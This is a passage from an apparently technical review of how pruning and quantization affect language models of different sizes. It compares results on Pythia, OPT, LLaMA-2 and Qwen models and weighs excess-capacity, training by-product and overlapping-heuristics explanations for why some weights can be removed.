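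Damage other than deletion gave similar results. When the copying heads' weights were rounded to 4 bits, the share of the deficit that became harm rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In the OPT family, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion.

### Why these results differ

The disagreement can't come from comparing different model families, because both results appear within the OPT family. SparseGPT did less harm to OPT-6.7B (0.06 nats) than to OPT-125M (0.29 nats), but the larger model repaired less of the damage to its copying heads.

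Both results can be true because harm depends on both the size of the deficit and how much of it the network repairs. SparseGPT is designed to remove weights whose removal does little damage, and a larger model may have more of them. Suppose pruning half of a small model causes a deficit of 0.5, and the rest of the network repairs 80% of it. Pruning half of a large model causes a deficit of only 0.1, and the rest of the network repairs 20% of it. The remaining harm is 0.10 in the small model and 0.08 in the large one. Gupta and colleagues gave all the models about the same deficit, so their experiment measures only repair.

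#### Average loss and single abilities

Larger models might also keep a good average while losing particular abilities. The task results for ETAPS give some evidence against this. Randrianantenaina and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 models on seven multiple-choice tasks, including science questions and pronoun resolution. At 70% sparsity, the 13B model lost fewer points than the 7B model on every task, with an average loss of 7.1 points against 11.0. At 90% sparsity, both lost about 21 points, leaving them at 42% and 39%. Guessing would score about 36%, so neither could fall much further.

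Pruning can still damage an ability far more than the average loss suggests. When Jang and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B to 70% sparsity, its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 6.93 to 9.00, while its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, fell from 87.6% to 28.1%. In one example, the pruned model still wrote fluently but didn't multiply the overtime rate by the number of overtime hours. These results come from a single model, so they don't show whether the problem grows with model size.

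#### Weights and heads

Pruning individual weights does less damage than pruning the same share of whole heads, but this doesn't explain why the trend with model size differs between studies. Simoncini and colleagues deleted whole heads and neurons, and larger image models lost much less than smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues only rounded the weights of the copying heads, without removing the heads, and larger models still repaired less.

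How researchers choose the parts to damage matters more. Large models did better when a method picked the least important parts, as SparseGPT does with weights and the learned ranking does with heads and neurons. They did worse when researchers damaged important parts, either by design, as with the copying heads, or because of a poor score, as with magnitude pruning of the OPT models. Large models may thus have more parts they can do without, but less protection when pruning hits an important one. The Pythia experiment supports the second claim, but only for one task.

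#### Data per weight

A model that sees more training data per weight should have less spare capacity. Experiments by Urdshals and colleagues fit this, since most of the Pythia models became harder to quantize as they trained. Those experiments varied the amount of training at a fixed model size. Data per weight also differs between sizes, because all the Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens. The 12B model saw about a thirtieth as much data per weight as the 410M model, so it should have more spare capacity.

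The Pythia repair result is the opposite of what this predicts. The prediction does fit the OPT results at 50% sparsity and the LLaMA-2 results with ETAPS, because Meta trained all sizes of each family on the same amount of text. But the larger models in each family therefore had less data per weight, so the results can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data per weight. Separating them would take several models of one size, trained on different amounts of text and pruned in the same way. For a fair test, the retraining would also have to be long enough that more of it made little difference.

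### What the explanations predict about size

Each of the three explanations for removable weights implies something different about larger models.

| Explanation | Prediction for a larger model | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess capacity | With the same task and data, it can lose a larger share of its weights | OPT at 50% sparsity; image models | Little or no advantage at 95% sparsity; mixed results for text embeddings |
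| By-product of training | After pruning, it beats a dense model of the same size | OPT and Qwen2.5 pairs, by narrow margins; some image models | LLaMA-2-70B at 90% sparsity, after short retraining |
| Overlapping heuristics | If it has more mechanisms for each job, it repairs more of any given damage | More backup heads respond in Pythia-12B | Pythia-12B repairs less overall |

Excess capacity explains the results best at moderate sparsity. If a task needed a fixed number of weights, larger models' advantage should grow at higher sparsity, where a small model would run out of weights first. For example, a task that needs 100 million weights leaves 90% of a billion-weight model spare and 99% of a ten-billion-weight model. The results at 95% and 99% sparsity don't fit this prediction at all. A likely reason is that language modelling doesn't need a fixed number of weights. A larger model learns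 more about the text, which is why its dense loss is lower, so it also has more to lose when pruned. Short retraining may account for some of the shortfall, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

The by-product explanation is harder to test, because a pruned model and a small dense model usually differ in their training as well. In a family of image models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, Simoncini and colleagues found that pruned versions of the 3B and 7B models did better than the dense 2B and 5B models for the same amount of computation. They did not retrain the pruned models, so retraining can't explain the advantage. Training a large model and then deleting parts of it seems to have produced a better small model than training a small one directly. This is consistent with the extra weights helping training, but a few comparisons within one family can't show that it is generally true.

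Overlapping heuristics would make larger models more prunable only if those models also had more independent ways of doing each job. The Pythia experiment is the only direct test here, and its results are mixed. The 12B model had far more heads that responded when the copying heads failed, and blocking those heads did harm, so the model had some form of backup. But the whole network's response restored less of the lost margin than it did in the small models. The experiment also did not test whether the heads that responded use different heuristics.
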